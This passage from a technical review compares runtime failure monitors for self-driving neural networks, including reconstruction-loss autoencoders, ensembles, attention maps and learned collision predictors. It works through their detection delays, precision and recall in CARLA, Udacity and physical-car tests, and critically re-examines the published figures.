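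CARLA's rain setting runs from 0 to 100, but the 8,160 training images and 2,040 calibration images were all taken at settings from 0 to 20. In this setup, rain changes the camera images but doesn't make the road slippery, so any additional crashes come from wrong distance estimates.

Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 drives at 20 frames per second, with the rain growing heavier by 0.1 to 0.5 points per frame. The rain stayed within the training range in 108 drives and went above 20 in the other 92. They measured the detection delay from the frame where the rain passed 20 to the alarm.

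They also tested deep support vector data description (SVDD), which learns from ordinary images alone but doesn't score reconstructions. It trains a network to place ordinary images close to a single point, then scores each new image by its distance from that point. SVDD gives only one p-value per frame, so the detector combines the p-values of the last N frames.

| Detector and N | False alarms, out of 108 | Missed drives, out of 92 | Average delay in frames | In seconds |
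|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 5 | 2 | 0 | 17.91 | 0.90 |
| VAE, 5 | 0 | 0 | 19.84 | 0.99 |
| VAE, 10 | 0 | 0 | 18.65 | 0.93 |
| VAE, 10 | 0 | 0 | 19.30 | 0.97 |
| VAE, 20 | 2 | 0 | 17.63 | 0.88 |
| VAE, 20 | 0 | 0 | 18.46 | 0.92 |
| SVDD, 5 | 2 | 0 | 15.12 | 0.76 |
| SVDD, 5 | 1 | 0 | 20.85 | 1.04 |
| SVDD, 10 | 1 | 0 | 14.38 | 0.72 |
| SVDD, 10 | 0 | 0 | 17.78 | 0.89 |
| SVDD, 20 | 1 | 0 | 12.02 | 0.60 |
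| SVDD, 20 | 0 | 0 | 13.29 | 0.66 |

(Rows with the same N differ in their alarm thresholds and, for some VAE rows, in δ.)

Both detectors caught every drive in which the rain went beyond the training range. With settings that produced no false alarms, the VAE took 0.92 to 0.99 seconds to detect the rain and SVDD took 0.66 to 0.89, so reconstructing the image gave no advantage here.

The delays were partly due to the rain increasing slowly. In 18 frames, its intensity rose by only 2 to 9 points on the 100-point scale, so the VAE was reacting to fairly small departures from its training images. A sudden downpour would probably have set off the alarm sooner.

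The absence of false alarms in the 108 ordinary drives is weak evidence that the detector rarely raises them. If each drive lasted about seven seconds, like the paper's example, they add up to about 13 minutes. A detector that averaged 14 false alarms per hour would have about a 5% chance of raising none in that time. The drives also repeated the same manoeuvre, so there was little variety to cause false alarms.

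### Can the lead time be worked out?

The delay is the time between a change in the images and the monitor's warning, whereas the lead times in the Udacity tests measure how long before a failure the warning came. A monitor with a one-second delay could warn ten seconds before a crash or only after it.

The paper doesn't contain enough information to calculate the average lead time between alarm and crash. Cai and Koutsoukos stopped each drive when the alarm sounded, so no crash could follow, and they don't report how many of the 92 drives would otherwise have crashed.

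One plotted drive ended in a crash. The rain level passed 20 after two seconds, the error in the estimated distance grew to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the one in front. With an average delay, the alarm would have sounded about 2.9 seconds into the drive. Even without braking, a car at 100 kilometres per hour needs 3.6 seconds to cover 100 metres, and in the ordinary example the car took seven seconds to stop. The alarm would therefore probably have sounded between 0.7 and 4 seconds before the crash.

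### Painted lines on the road

The second experiment used the driving network that comes with CARLA, which CARLA's developers trained by imitation on 14 hours of human driving. Earlier researchers had found that black lines painted on the road could make such a network steer off course. Cai and Koutsoukos trained their detectors on 506 images without painted lines and kept 127 for calibration. They then ran 105 drives around a right-hand corner, varying the position and angle of the lines.

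The car crashed in 69 of the 105 drives. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105, but the paper doesn't give the times of the alarms or crashes. For one drive that ended in a crash, it shows p-values near zero and a very large martingale.

Counted as failure predictions, the alarms had 100% recall and 66% precision, since no crash followed 36 of them. An alarm that was always on would have done equally well, because 66% of the drives ended in a crash. The paper also reports no drives without painted lines, so it gives no false positive rate. The experiment shows that the detectors could flag the lines as unusual, but not that they could predict which lines would cause a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos leave that question to further research.

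### When the distance estimate is wrong

The same research group tried to connect the reconstruction more closely to the network's mistakes. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020) merged the distance network with the VAE so that the code depended on the estimated distance. They then altered the camera images very slightly so that the network estimated about 100 metres even when the stopped car was close. The VAE reconstructed a distant car, which didn't match the image, so the reconstruction error rose.

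This detector raised no false alarms in 100 normal drives and missed none of 100 drives with altered images. Its average delay was 1 to 9 frames, or 0.05 to 0.45 seconds, depending on the settings. The team again stopped each drive at the alarm, so these figures aren't lead times either. The design requires engineers to replace the distance network, whereas SelfOracle can monitor an existing network from outside.

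The reconstruction isn't always poor when the distance estimate is wrong. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021), a follow-up with the merged network, tested heavier rain, a lead vehicle twice the usual size, and a network whose training images included no distances between 15 and 45 metres. It also tried weighting each pixel's error by how much that pixel influenced the distance estimate, calculated with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a network from its output to its input.

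| Test drives | Plain reconstruction error | Error weighted by relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain: missed | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Larger vehicle: missed | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Distances absent from training: missed | 11 to 14 of 50 | 2 to 3 of 50 |
| Ordinary drives: false alarms | 0 of 50 | 3 to 4 of 50 |

The network made large errors when the lead car was at distances missing from the training data, yet the plain detector missed 22% to 28% of these drives. The road and weather were familiar, and only the lead car's position and apparent size were new. Averaging the reconstruction loss over the whole image probably diluted that difference. The weighted detector caught most of the drives that the plain one missed, but it raised false alarms in 6% to 8% of ordinary drives, which lasted only seconds.

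### Scoring the code instead of the reconstruction

A VAE can also detect unfamiliar images without decoding them. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, scored each image by how far its code distribution was from the reference distribution, using the same formula as the second term of the VAE's training loss. A number in the code with mean μ and standard deviation 1 adds μ²/2 to the score, so a mean of 0.1 adds 0.005 and a mean of 3 adds 4.5.

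The detector uses a β-VAE, which multiplies the second term of the loss by a constant β, here 1.4. This is meant to make individual numbers in the code respond to separate features of the scene, such as rain or brightness. The detector uses only the five of the code's 30 numbers that varied most between scenes with different rain or brightness. Choosing them requires training images labelled with those features, which SelfOracle doesn't need. The detector then calculates p-values, a martingale over the last 20 frames and a running total, much like Cai and Koutsoukos's detector.

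The test car used DAVE-2 and moved at only 0.5 metres per second, with 13 frames per second. Training covered rain and brightness settings from 0 to 50%. In four test scenes, rain rose from 40% to 60%, brightness rose from 25% to 60%, both rose together, or the car drove on a new stretch of road. A fifth scene stayed within the training range.

The detector achieved an F₁ score of 97% over three of the scenes: the ordinary one, the new road, and the one with both changes. The paper swaps the formulas for precision and recall, but this doesn't affect the F₁ score, which combines the two with equal weight.

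Ramakrishna and colleagues compared it with two reconstruction-based VAEs, one trained for changes in rain and the other for changes in brightness, and with a combination of the two that raised an alarm if either VAE did. The differences in delay were tiny.

| Detector | Average delay in frames | In seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Five numbers from the code | 12.6 | 0.97 |
| Single reconstruction-based VAE | 13.0 | 1.00 |
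| Pair of reconstruction-based VAEs | 12.9 | 0.99 |
| Single SVDD | 11.0 | 0.85 |

The code was more clearly useful for identifying the cause. Ramakrishna and colleagues used one number in the code to indicate rain and another to indicate brightness. On the new road, the main detector raised an alarm while both indicators stayed below their thresholds, which correctly suggested another cause. The paper reports a precision of 46% for this, against about 1% for the alternatives. That comparison is harsh on the reconstruction-based monitors, because they correctly flagged the scene as unfamiliar but the scoring counted their alarms as false reports of rain or brightness.

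When the detector raised an alarm, CARLA's built-in autopilot took over the steering. The paper describes a drive without this safeguard in which the car hit a wall in 60% rain, but it doesn't report how many crashes these takeovers prevented or how early the alarms came.

### Do the results hold up in a retest?

In *CODiT*, another group (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) got much worse results from the reconstruction-based detector. They retested it and the code-based detector on CARLA drives recorded in clear daylight, with gradually increasing fog, snow or darkness added by image-editing software. The table gives the AUC, where guessing would score 0.50.

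| Added condition | Reconstruction-based VAE | Code-based β-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Night | 0.51 | 0.96 |

The reconstruction-based detector was barely better than guessing. Kaur and colleagues, who were presenting a rival detector that scored 0.97 or more in all three conditions, don't explain why. One possible reason is that their drives were more varied than repeated approaches to a stopped car, so reconstruction errors on ordinary images varied more and hid the effect of the weather. The size of the code may also matter, since the VAE in the original braking test used 1,024 numbers, perhaps enough to reproduce fog or snow.

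Fog was also the one condition in which the code-based detector did worse than guessing. Fog removes detail, which may have moved the codes closer to the reference distribution. The detector flags only codes far from that distribution, so foggy images would then score as more normal than clear ones.

Both detectors also did poorly when Kaur and colleagues simulated a frozen camera that kept sending the same image. Each frame looks normal on its own, so its reconstruction error gives no sign of a problem, although a car steering by a frozen image would soon be in danger. Kaur and colleagues measured only whether the detectors recognised the altered images and did not count crashes.

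### Has anyone tested reconstruction loss on crashes in traffic?

*EvoEye*, by Cheng and colleagues, measured how long before collisions with other vehicles SelfOracle raised its alarms, and found only short warnings. It appears to be the only CARLA study from 2025 or 2026 to have measured this.

Other recent CARLA studies predict collisions from different signals. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) base their monitor on the driving network's internal representations and compare it with three others, none of which uses reconstruction loss. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) uses a model that combines video and language.

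## Do other signals predict driving failures better?

Of the alternatives to reconstruction loss, disagreement among several copies of the driving network has been the most successful. In the 2024 Udacity test by Grewal and colleagues, a monitor that compared 50 copies had a mean F₃ score of 94%, against 75% for SelfOracle. Two other alternatives in the test did no better than SelfOracle or did clearly worse.

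### What the autoencoder can't see

An autoencoder's reconstruction loss on a given frame does not depend on which network is driving, so replacing a well-trained DAVE-2 with a damaged copy would not change it. Grewal and colleagues call this the main criticism of SelfOracle, because its only connection with the driving network is that both learned from the same images. Stocco and colleagues conclude in their paper on ThirdEye, a rival monitor, that such monitors can react only to corrupted or very unfamiliar images. These monitors would miss failures caused by poor training or a bug in the network.

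The argument for reconstruction loss is that a monitor using it needs no access to the driving network, so it works with any network. In the SelfOracle paper, Stocco and colleagues point out that their monitor doesn't depend on the network's architecture and requires no changes to it. Monitors that use internal signals require access to the network and expert knowledge of it, and some of those signals are unreliable. The 2020 results support the argument for bad weather, where SelfOracle's recall was similar for three quite different driving networks.

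SelfOracle still needs the images that the driving network learned from, or very similar ones. An engineer who bought a driving system without its training images could train an autoencoder on other recordings, but a high loss would then show only that the scene was new to the autoencoder.

### Why does it catch some faulty networks in sunshine?

In the 2024 test, SelfOracle raised an alarm one second before 82% of the faulty networks' failures, even though the cars drove in sunshine. One hypothesis is that it detected the unusual camera views from a drifting car.

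None of these studies tested the hypothesis directly, for instance by steering a healthy car off-centre in sunshine and recording the loss. The ThirdEye paper contains indirect evidence, because it scored SelfOracle on faulty networks using both the highest and the average loss in each one-second window.

| Time before the failure | Recall with the highest loss | Recall with the average loss |
|---|---|---|
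| 1 second | 97% | 59% |
| 2 seconds | 70% | 9% |
| 3 seconds | 54% | 3% |

The thresholds allowed 5% of ordinary sunny windows to raise an alarm, so 3% recall is no better than chance. Three seconds before a failure, the loss had some brief peaks but no lasting rise. By the last second, it was often high for most of the window. This would be expected if the view changed only when the car was already leaving the road.

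They also describe a failure in which a damaged copy of DAVE-2 missed a right-hand bend and drove straight on. The view did change, but too late for a warning, and the reconstruction loss crossed the threshold only after the car had left the road.

SelfOracle's training images may delay its response further. The original autoencoder was trained on images from side cameras and shifted images as well as those from the centre camera, so the view during a small drift would be fairly similar to its training data.

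### Three ways to measure a driving network's uncertainty

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design and training images, but different random starting weights and image order. All of them learn to steer correctly in scenes like the training images. Training doesn't force them to agree in other scenes, so their steering there can depend on their starting weights.

The monitor gives each camera image to every network and calculates the variance of their steering angles:

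s² = (1/N) × Σ (yₙ − ȳ)²

Here N is the number of networks, yₙ is the angle from network n, and ȳ is the average angle. The invented example below has five networks.

| Scene | Steering angles | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend in sunshine | 2.0°, 2.1°, 1.9°, 2.0°, 2.0° | 2.0° | 0.06° |
| Same bend in fog | −4°, 1°, 6°, 2°, 5° | 2.0° | 3.5° |

The average angle is the same in both scenes, and only the spread shows that the networks' predictions have become unreliable. The method fails if all the networks make the same mistake. For example, if the training data paired a type of bend with the wrong steering angle, they would all learn that angle and the spread would be small.

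MC-Dropout, which Stocco and Tonella used to choose frames for retraining, gets a similar spread of predictions from a single network by switching off random nodes. It needs less memory than a large ensemble, but engineers must add dropout layers if the network lacks them. Grewal and colleagues added them between all the layers of DAVE-2 and retrained it. Networks with more than 40% of their nodes switched off could no longer complete a lap.

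ThirdEye uses attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the steering angle. If f(x) is the angle for image x, the map is the derivative ∂f(x)/∂x, calculated for every pixel. This derivative can fluctuate sharply between almost identical images, so Stocco and colleagues added random noise to 20 copies of each image and averaged the maps. In normal driving, the edges of the lane influence the angle most, but in their example from a few seconds before a failure, much of the strongest influence comes from the background.

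They scored each attention map in three ways: by its average brightness, by its change since the previous frame, and by the loss when a VAE reconstructed it. The third way applies SelfOracle's method to attention maps instead of camera images. With the same threshold and windows, reconstructing attention maps gave a mean F₃ of 85%, compared with 57% for camera images. Reconstruction loss can therefore predict failures well when the image contains information about the driving network.

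### Which signal did best in the 2024 test?

Grewal and colleagues compared the methods on recordings with extreme weather, moderate weather and faulty networks, and averaged the results for one, two and three seconds before a failure. The first four columns give F₃ scores.

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty networks | Mean F₃ | Mean recall | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
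| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 90% | 93% | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 87% | 93% | 95% | 92% | 96% | 79% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87% | 89% | 93% | 90% | 94% | 78% |
| MC-Dropout, 32 runs | 71% | 67% | 90% | 76% | 92% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 92% | 76% | 57% | 75% | 79% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 66% | 47% | 84% | 66% | 88% | 24% |

SelfOracle did worst on faulty networks, which is consistent with the objection. In extreme weather, it did better than every rival except the ensemble of 50. The paper concludes that ensembles outperform SelfOracle under all conditions, but only the largest one did.

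The abstract also reports that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with relatively few networks. In extreme weather, the ensembles of 5 and 10 networks had a precision of only 42%, or about 14 false alarms for every 10 correct ones. SelfOracle had a precision of 72%, or about 4 false alarms for every 10 correct ones.

The F₃ score hides much of this difference because it gives recall far more weight:

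F₃ = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

A monitor with 42% precision and perfect recall still has an F3 score of about 88%. Engineers who want to avoid false alarms might therefore prefer SelfOracle to a small ensemble in extreme weather. In moderate weather, the ensemble of 5 was clearly better, with slightly higher recall and 91% precision, compared with 44% for SelfOracle.

Even 100% precision is less impressive than it sounds. The recordings included only one sunny lap per benchmark for setting thresholds, and the method section describes counting false alarms in sunny drives. If those were the same laps, 100% precision could mean no false alarms in a single lap that also helped set the threshold.

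The test gave the newer methods more chances to do well. Grewal and colleagues tried 30 ensembles and 63 MC-Dropout configurations, then reported the best three of each. They tested only one version of SelfOracle, which used the two-number code that Stocco and Tonella had already improved on. This imbalance is unlikely to explain the 19-percentage-point gap between SelfOracle and the largest ensemble, but it makes the one-point gap between SelfOracle and MC-Dropout meaningless. The one-point gap was also not statistically significant.

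A small ensemble was fast enough to use. On the same desktop processor, an ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle.

### Did the ensembles detect the faults themselves?

The ensemble results for faulty networks don't show the value of looking inside the driving network, because the ensembles didn't include the networks that failed. The recordings came from the earlier ThirdEye study, in which faulty networks did the driving. Grewal and colleagues trained new copies of DAVE-2 to score those images and kept only copies that could drive several laps without a failure. The spread in steering angles therefore measured how much healthy networks differed on images recorded while a faulty network drove.

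Neither the ensembles nor SelfOracle had access to the faulty driving networks. Three seconds before a failure, the ensembles caught 81% to 87% of cases and SelfOracle caught 41%. The camera images must therefore have contained signs of trouble that reconstruction loss mostly missed, which weakens the objection that SelfOracle fails because it has no access to the driving network.

The likely reason is that the two signals respond to different changes in an image. Reconstruction loss gives every pixel the same weight, so a slightly wrong position on the road may barely affect it. An ensemble compares steering angles, which depend mainly on where the road is. A car that has started to weave or enter a bend on the wrong line might produce images with low reconstruction loss but be hard to steer back on course, so healthy networks would predict different steering angles.

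An ensemble could therefore monitor a driving network without access to its internals, much as SelfOracle does. Its training images would need to be paired with steering angles, which an autoencoder doesn't require.

Stocco and colleagues computed ThirdEye's attention maps from the 20 damaged networks themselves, so it did use the faulty networks' internals. When it scored the change between maps, it caught 99% to 100% of those networks' failures at all three distances. But the researchers took the threshold from a healthy network's laps, and a damaged network may produce unusual maps all the time. They similarly suggest that these networks are always fairly uncertain. An alarm that sounded throughout the drive would reach almost perfect recall without indicating when the car would crash. Engineers could still use it to identify a network that was not ready for use.

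### Why did ThirdEye's own paper rank it first?

The 2022 and 2024 studies used largely the same recordings but ranked ThirdEye and SelfOracle in opposite orders. The table gives F₃ scores, with ThirdEye using the change between attention maps to predict failures.

| Benchmark | ThirdEye, 2022 | SelfOracle, 2022 | ThirdEye, 2024 | SelfOracle, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 80% | 33% | 66% | 92% |
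| Moderate weather | 80% | 69% | 47% | 76% |
| Faulty networks | 96% | 69% | 84% | 57% |
| Mean | 85% | 57% | 66% | 75% |

ThirdEye was 27 points ahead on faulty networks in both studies, and their results conflict only on weather. Stocco and Tonella worked on both papers, so the conflict probably comes from the scoring rather than from two groups each favouring their own tool.

One difference is the alarm threshold. In 2022, Stocco and colleagues accepted a 5% false-alarm rate for both methods. In 2024, each method was tested at the rate that worked best for it, which was still 5% for ThirdEye but 1% for SelfOracle. The stricter threshold helps explain why SelfOracle's precision in extreme weather rose from 23% to 72%.

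The threshold can't explain all the differences between the two studies' results. A stricter threshold can't increase recall by itself, yet SelfOracle's recall in extreme weather rose from 87% to 95%. ThirdEye's mean precision also fell from 44% to 24% with the accepted rate unchanged. The other main difference is that the 2022 study divided the recordings into windows of 15 frames, while the 2024 study used windows of one second. The number of failures also fell from 349 to 265. Grewal and colleagues acknowledge that the new windows changed the results for both older methods.

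SelfOracle's lowest score in 2022 is also doubtful. For extreme weather, the paper reports 23% precision, 87% recall and an F₃ score of 33%, but that precision and recall give an F₃ score of 68%. Averaging over separate weather conditions could explain some of the difference, since the average of several F₃ scores needn't equal the F₃ score calculated from average precision and recall. ThirdEye's figures in the same row do fit the formula. With 68% in place of 33%, SelfOracle's overall mean would rise from 57% to about 69%, and ThirdEye's lead would shrink from 28 points to 16.

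The 2024 comparison is fairer for weather because its windows have the same length in every drive and each method has a suitable threshold. But those thresholds were chosen using the test results, so the comparison shows what SelfOracle can do with a well-chosen threshold. With the threshold fixed at 5% in advance, as in 2022, ThirdEye may still be the better choice.

### Does training on collisions help?

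SelfOracle, the ensembles, MC-Dropout and ThirdEye learn only from ordinary driving. Several monitors from 2026 instead learn from simulated or recorded failures, which simulators can now supply in large numbers.

EvoEye, by Cheng and colleagues, monitors Apollo, a driving system made of separate modules. It reads the messages between them, which contain the positions of detected road users, their predicted paths, the car's planned path, and its steering, throttle and braking commands. A small network combines the last ten frames of these signals and estimates the probability of a collision within three seconds.

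EvoEye was trained on 107 highway drives with cars cutting in, 33 of which ended in a collision, and 177 drives through an intersection, 110 of which ended in a collision. The test used 100 new highway drives with 25 collisions and 177 new intersection drives with 92 collisions. EvoEye is the only one of the three 2026 studies here with a reconstruction baseline, a version of SelfOracle adapted to Apollo's camera images. Its other two baselines are time-to-collision, which uses the distance and relative speed of nearby cars, and responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of rules for safe distances.

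The table gives recall for individual frames, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of frames in safe drives.

| Monitor | Recall, highway | AUC, highway | Recall, intersection | AUC, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoEye | 47% | 0.872 | 76% | 0.965 |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 0.782 | 53% | 0.903 |
| RSS | 32% | 0.688 | 27% | 0.668 |
| Time-to-collision | 23% | 0.711 | 22% | 0.663 |

EvoEye also warned earlier, an average of 2.31 seconds ahead on the highway and 2.48 at the intersection, compared with 1.10 and 1.67 for SelfOracle. Its alarms were steadier too, with ten warnings in a row before 35% of highway collisions, compared with 12% for SelfOracle. SelfOracle detected more highway collisions than EvoEye only when a single flagged frame counted as a detection (97% against 81%).

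Further training on simulated drives that exposed the monitor's mistakes raised its highway recall from 47% to 54%. Training on randomly chosen extra drives raised it to 51%, so most of the improvement came from having more data.

SelfOracle's results at the intersection are surprisingly good for a monitor trained without any collisions. Its loss may have risen because of the location rather than the danger. All the drives passed through the same intersection, and if images of it were harder to reconstruct than images of the approach road, the loss would rise near where cars collided.

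EvoEye's advantage over SelfOracle may come from its training, so it doesn't show that messages between modules are a better signal than camera images. EvoEye was trained on collisions in the same two types of scenario used in the test, while SelfOracle was trained only on normal images. An autoencoder's loss might also predict failures better if a second network were trained on collisions to interpret it, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test this.

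### Do internal signals add anything to what a car plans to do?

SRP, by Liang and colleagues, reads the internal representations of a driving network, meaning the lists of numbers it calculates for nearby road users, the car itself and the map. The monitor gives each of these items a risk score and combines the scores with

g = log((1/N) × Σ exp(rₙ))

where N is the number of items and rₙ is the score of item n. Suppose 49 items each score −4 and one dangerous car scores 3. A plain average would be about −3.9, which corresponds to a 2% risk on the monitor's scale. The formula gives about −0.9, or 30%. One dangerous car can therefore raise an alarm.

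Liang and colleagues tested three driving networks, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, on 220 CARLA routes, with 132 for training, 44 for choosing settings and 44 for testing. The monitor had to predict collisions, missed red lights or stop signs, and departures from the planned route within two seconds. Its AUC was 0.833 for DriveTransformer, 0.868 for UniAD and 0.853 for VAD. The best alternative was temporal consistency, which measures how much the car's recent plans and commands have changed. Its AUCs were 0.715, 0.751 and 0.810, in the same order.

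SRP's advantage was less consistent when the monitors used thresholds chosen in advance. With DriveTransformer, temporal consistency caught 60% of the failures and SRP caught 44%, even though SRP flagged slightly more of the safe frames. SRP still did better with the other two networks.

Part of SRP's advantage also came from training on labels for each type of failure, while the basic temporal consistency score used no labels. Liang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the temporal consistency signals, and with DriveTransformer it predicted failures about as well as an SRP that learned only whether a failure was coming.

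*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* tested this more directly. It gave one monitor the internal representations and another only observable information, then checked whether combining them helped. For the planning network VAD, the observable information was 24 numbers describing the car's current motion, route command and planned path. The data came from recordings of real driving. The audit also covered LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, using the predicted lanes as the observable information.

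| Failure to predict | Internal signals (AUC) | Observable signals (AUC) | Both (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path averages over 2 m from the human driver's | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Planned path comes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not reported |
| Lane map is wrong by over 0.5 m on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |

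Observable signals did better in three cases and equally well in the fourth, and adding the internal signals never clearly helped. The first result is partly circular, since the planned path helps define the failure. This is less of a problem for boundary contact and distance from road users, because the monitor received neither the map nor their true positions.

The audit and SRP made different comparisons, which may explain why they appear to disagree about VAD. SRP's main observable baseline was trained without failure labels, while both monitors in the audit were trained with them. The audit also evaluated single plans on recordings, so its failures are not crashes. Together, the results suggest that internal signals can predict failures, but that much of the same information is available from outside the network.

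Neither study included a reconstruction baseline. The closest signal in the audit was a score for how unusual a network's internal features were. For VAD, the score did little or no better than guessing, but for LaneSegNet its AUC was between 0.64 and 0.73, depending on the features.

Only Cheng and colleagues compared driving commands with reconstruction loss on the same drives. They trained a version of EvoEye on only the steering, throttle and braking commands. At the intersection, its F₁ score was 51%, the same as SelfOracle's, when both were set to flag 5% of safe frames. On the highway, it ranked frames about as well as SelfOracle (an AUC of 0.797 against 0.782), but its F₁ score was only 12%, against 21%. The commands alone were therefore not an adequate substitute for camera images on the highway, even though this version of EvoEye had learned from collisions.

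## Do the simulator findings carry over to real vehicles?

Many failures carry over to a physical car, but there is little evidence that autoencoder alarms do. One study compared a small physical car with its simulated copy and found that the two had equally severe outcomes in 58% of the paired test laps with distorted images. When another group checked a VAE's alarms against a physical car's recorded crashes, the alarms did worse than random alarms would have.

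The simulator results apply to a real car only if the same conditions make the car fail, the monitor's score rises before it fails, and the alarm threshold still works on real images.

### Do the same failures happen on a physical car?

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared the simulated and physical versions of a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car. The physical track was a loop 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, and the top speed was 1.4 metres per second. They built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and matched the camera's height, field of view and frame rate.

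The team trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch separately for each of the two cars, on 30 laps of human driving. All six networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the track. The team then distorted the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog or low contrast, each at five strengths. This gave 285 combinations of network, distortion and strength, and each car drove one lap in each. Another 72 laps used adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to mislead the network's steering. In total, the cars drove 642 laps with altered images.

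Each lap received a severity score from 0 (no failure) to 15, based on how early the car left the track and whether it got back on. With distorted images, the two cars' scores were the same in 58% of configurations. The physical car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%.

This is a strict comparison, because the score changes if a car leaves the track one sector later. The number of laps with any failure was more similar:

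| Distortion | Failures in simulation | Failures on the physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 45 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| Blur | 54 of 75 | 62 of 75 |
| Weather | 56 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 27 of 45 | 38 of 45 |
| Reduced resolution | 15 of 45 | 10 of 45 |
| All | 197 of 285 (69%) | 206 of 285 (72%) |

The physical car's failures were more serious, however. It left the track without recovering on 191 laps, compared with 152 in simulation. It was also much more sensitive to changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. The similar weather results offer little reassurance, because nearly every weather lap ended in failure for both cars, which left little room for them to differ.

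Failure in simulation predicted the physical car's result better than success did. About nine in ten configurations that failed in simulation also failed on the physical car. Of the 86 that the study lists as successful in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the physical car.

Some of the mismatches may have causes other than the simulator. The two cars used separately trained networks, and each car drove only one lap per configuration. Two laps by the same physical car might also have ended differently.

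The study also doesn't show how the physical car would drive in real fog. The fog was a digital effect added to its camera images, as in the simulator. Real fog would vary with distance and might leave droplets on the lens.

Adversarial images were less effective on the physical car. With Chauffeur, they caused failures on eight of 12 laps in simulation and none on the physical car. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella suggest that the natural variation and noise in real images weaken these attacks.

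### Did the network's uncertainty match?

The driving networks were more uncertain on the physical car than in simulation, even in ordinary laps. The difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella suggest that changing light and other real-world noise may explain the difference.

This result is only indirect evidence about autoencoders because it comes from measuring MC-Dropout uncertainty, not reconstruction loss. Camera noise might raise both scores, but a change in the background could raise the reconstruction loss without affecting the steering.

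The physical and simulated cars had statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles, but the physical car followed a less smooth path. For example, its motors responded with a delay that the simulator did not reproduce. A physical car can therefore reach positions, and record camera views, that are rare in simulation.

The team had to estimate the physical car's distance from the centre of the track. They used a neural network to make simulated images look real, then trained a second network to estimate the position from them. Its average error was 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the track's width. Engineers could use a similar estimate to choose frames for retraining an autoencoder, as Stocco and Tonella did with exact positions from the simulator.

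### Does reconstruction loss detect unfamiliar scenes on real roads?

Reconstruction loss can detect large changes. For *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection* (2018), Amini, Schwarting and colleagues collected about four hours of driving data around Boston in a full-size Toyota Prius. Their VAE was also the driving network, because one of the 25 numbers in its code was the steering command.

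The team drew 20 codes for each image and decoded them all. The novelty score compares the reconstruction error at each pixel with how much the 20 reconstructions vary there:

score = average over all pixels of |x − m| / s

Here x is the pixel's true value, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of its reconstructed values. An error of 0.2 counts as 4 where s is 0.05, but as only 1 where s is 0.2. Errors count for less in parts of the image where the VAE's reconstructions vary more. In the paper's examples, these areas included the distant horizon, nearby vehicles and snow beside the road. This scaling might reduce false alarms from unimportant detail, but it could also hide a nearby vehicle that matters.

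Amini and colleagues trained the VAE on daytime images and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores. The VAE flagged 97% of night-time frames and every frame from a camera malfunction that distorted the colours.

Night and a broken camera are much easier to detect than light rain. The threshold flagged 5% of the training frames by design, or 90 per minute at the camera's 30 frames per second. The paper doesn't report how often a new daytime drive would trigger an alarm. The images came from human-driven trips, and the team recorded no failures, so the results show only that the score can detect unfamiliar images.

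In *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021) tested detectors on simulated images from the Synthia dataset and real images from nuScenes, which contains recordings of city driving. They rebuilt the reconstruction-based detector that Cai and Koutsoukos had tested in CARLA, and an early version of the code-based detector by Ramakrishna and colleagues.

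The reconstruction-based detector, when trained on real images, separated dry from rainy real scenes with an AUC of 0.87. But at a threshold that caught 95% of the rainy images, its precision was only 65%. The test had 480 images of each kind, so the detector would have flagged about half of the dry ones. The nuScenes images include night drives and fast turns, which may make the loss on ordinary images vary more than on a sunny Udacity track.

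Fog was slightly harder to detect, and catching 95% of the foggy images meant flagging about 55% of the clear ones. Feng and colleagues then adjusted the reconstruction loss for images with less detail than the training images, such as foggy ones, which lowered the share of clear images flagged to about 26%. The same adjustment did not help with fog in the simulated images, so a test in simulation alone would not have shown its benefit.

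The team also trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on the other. For the two earlier detectors, six of the eight tests gave an AUC of about 0.5 or lower, no better than guessing. The reconstruction-based detector, however, reached an AUC of about 0.72 when it was trained on simulated images and tested on real ones, compared with 0.87 when it was trained on real images.

That is the direction that matters for moving a monitor from a simulator to a road, but the evidence is only one test with one kind of weather. The rain and fog were digital effects added to dry scenes. The test involved no driving network and recorded no failures.

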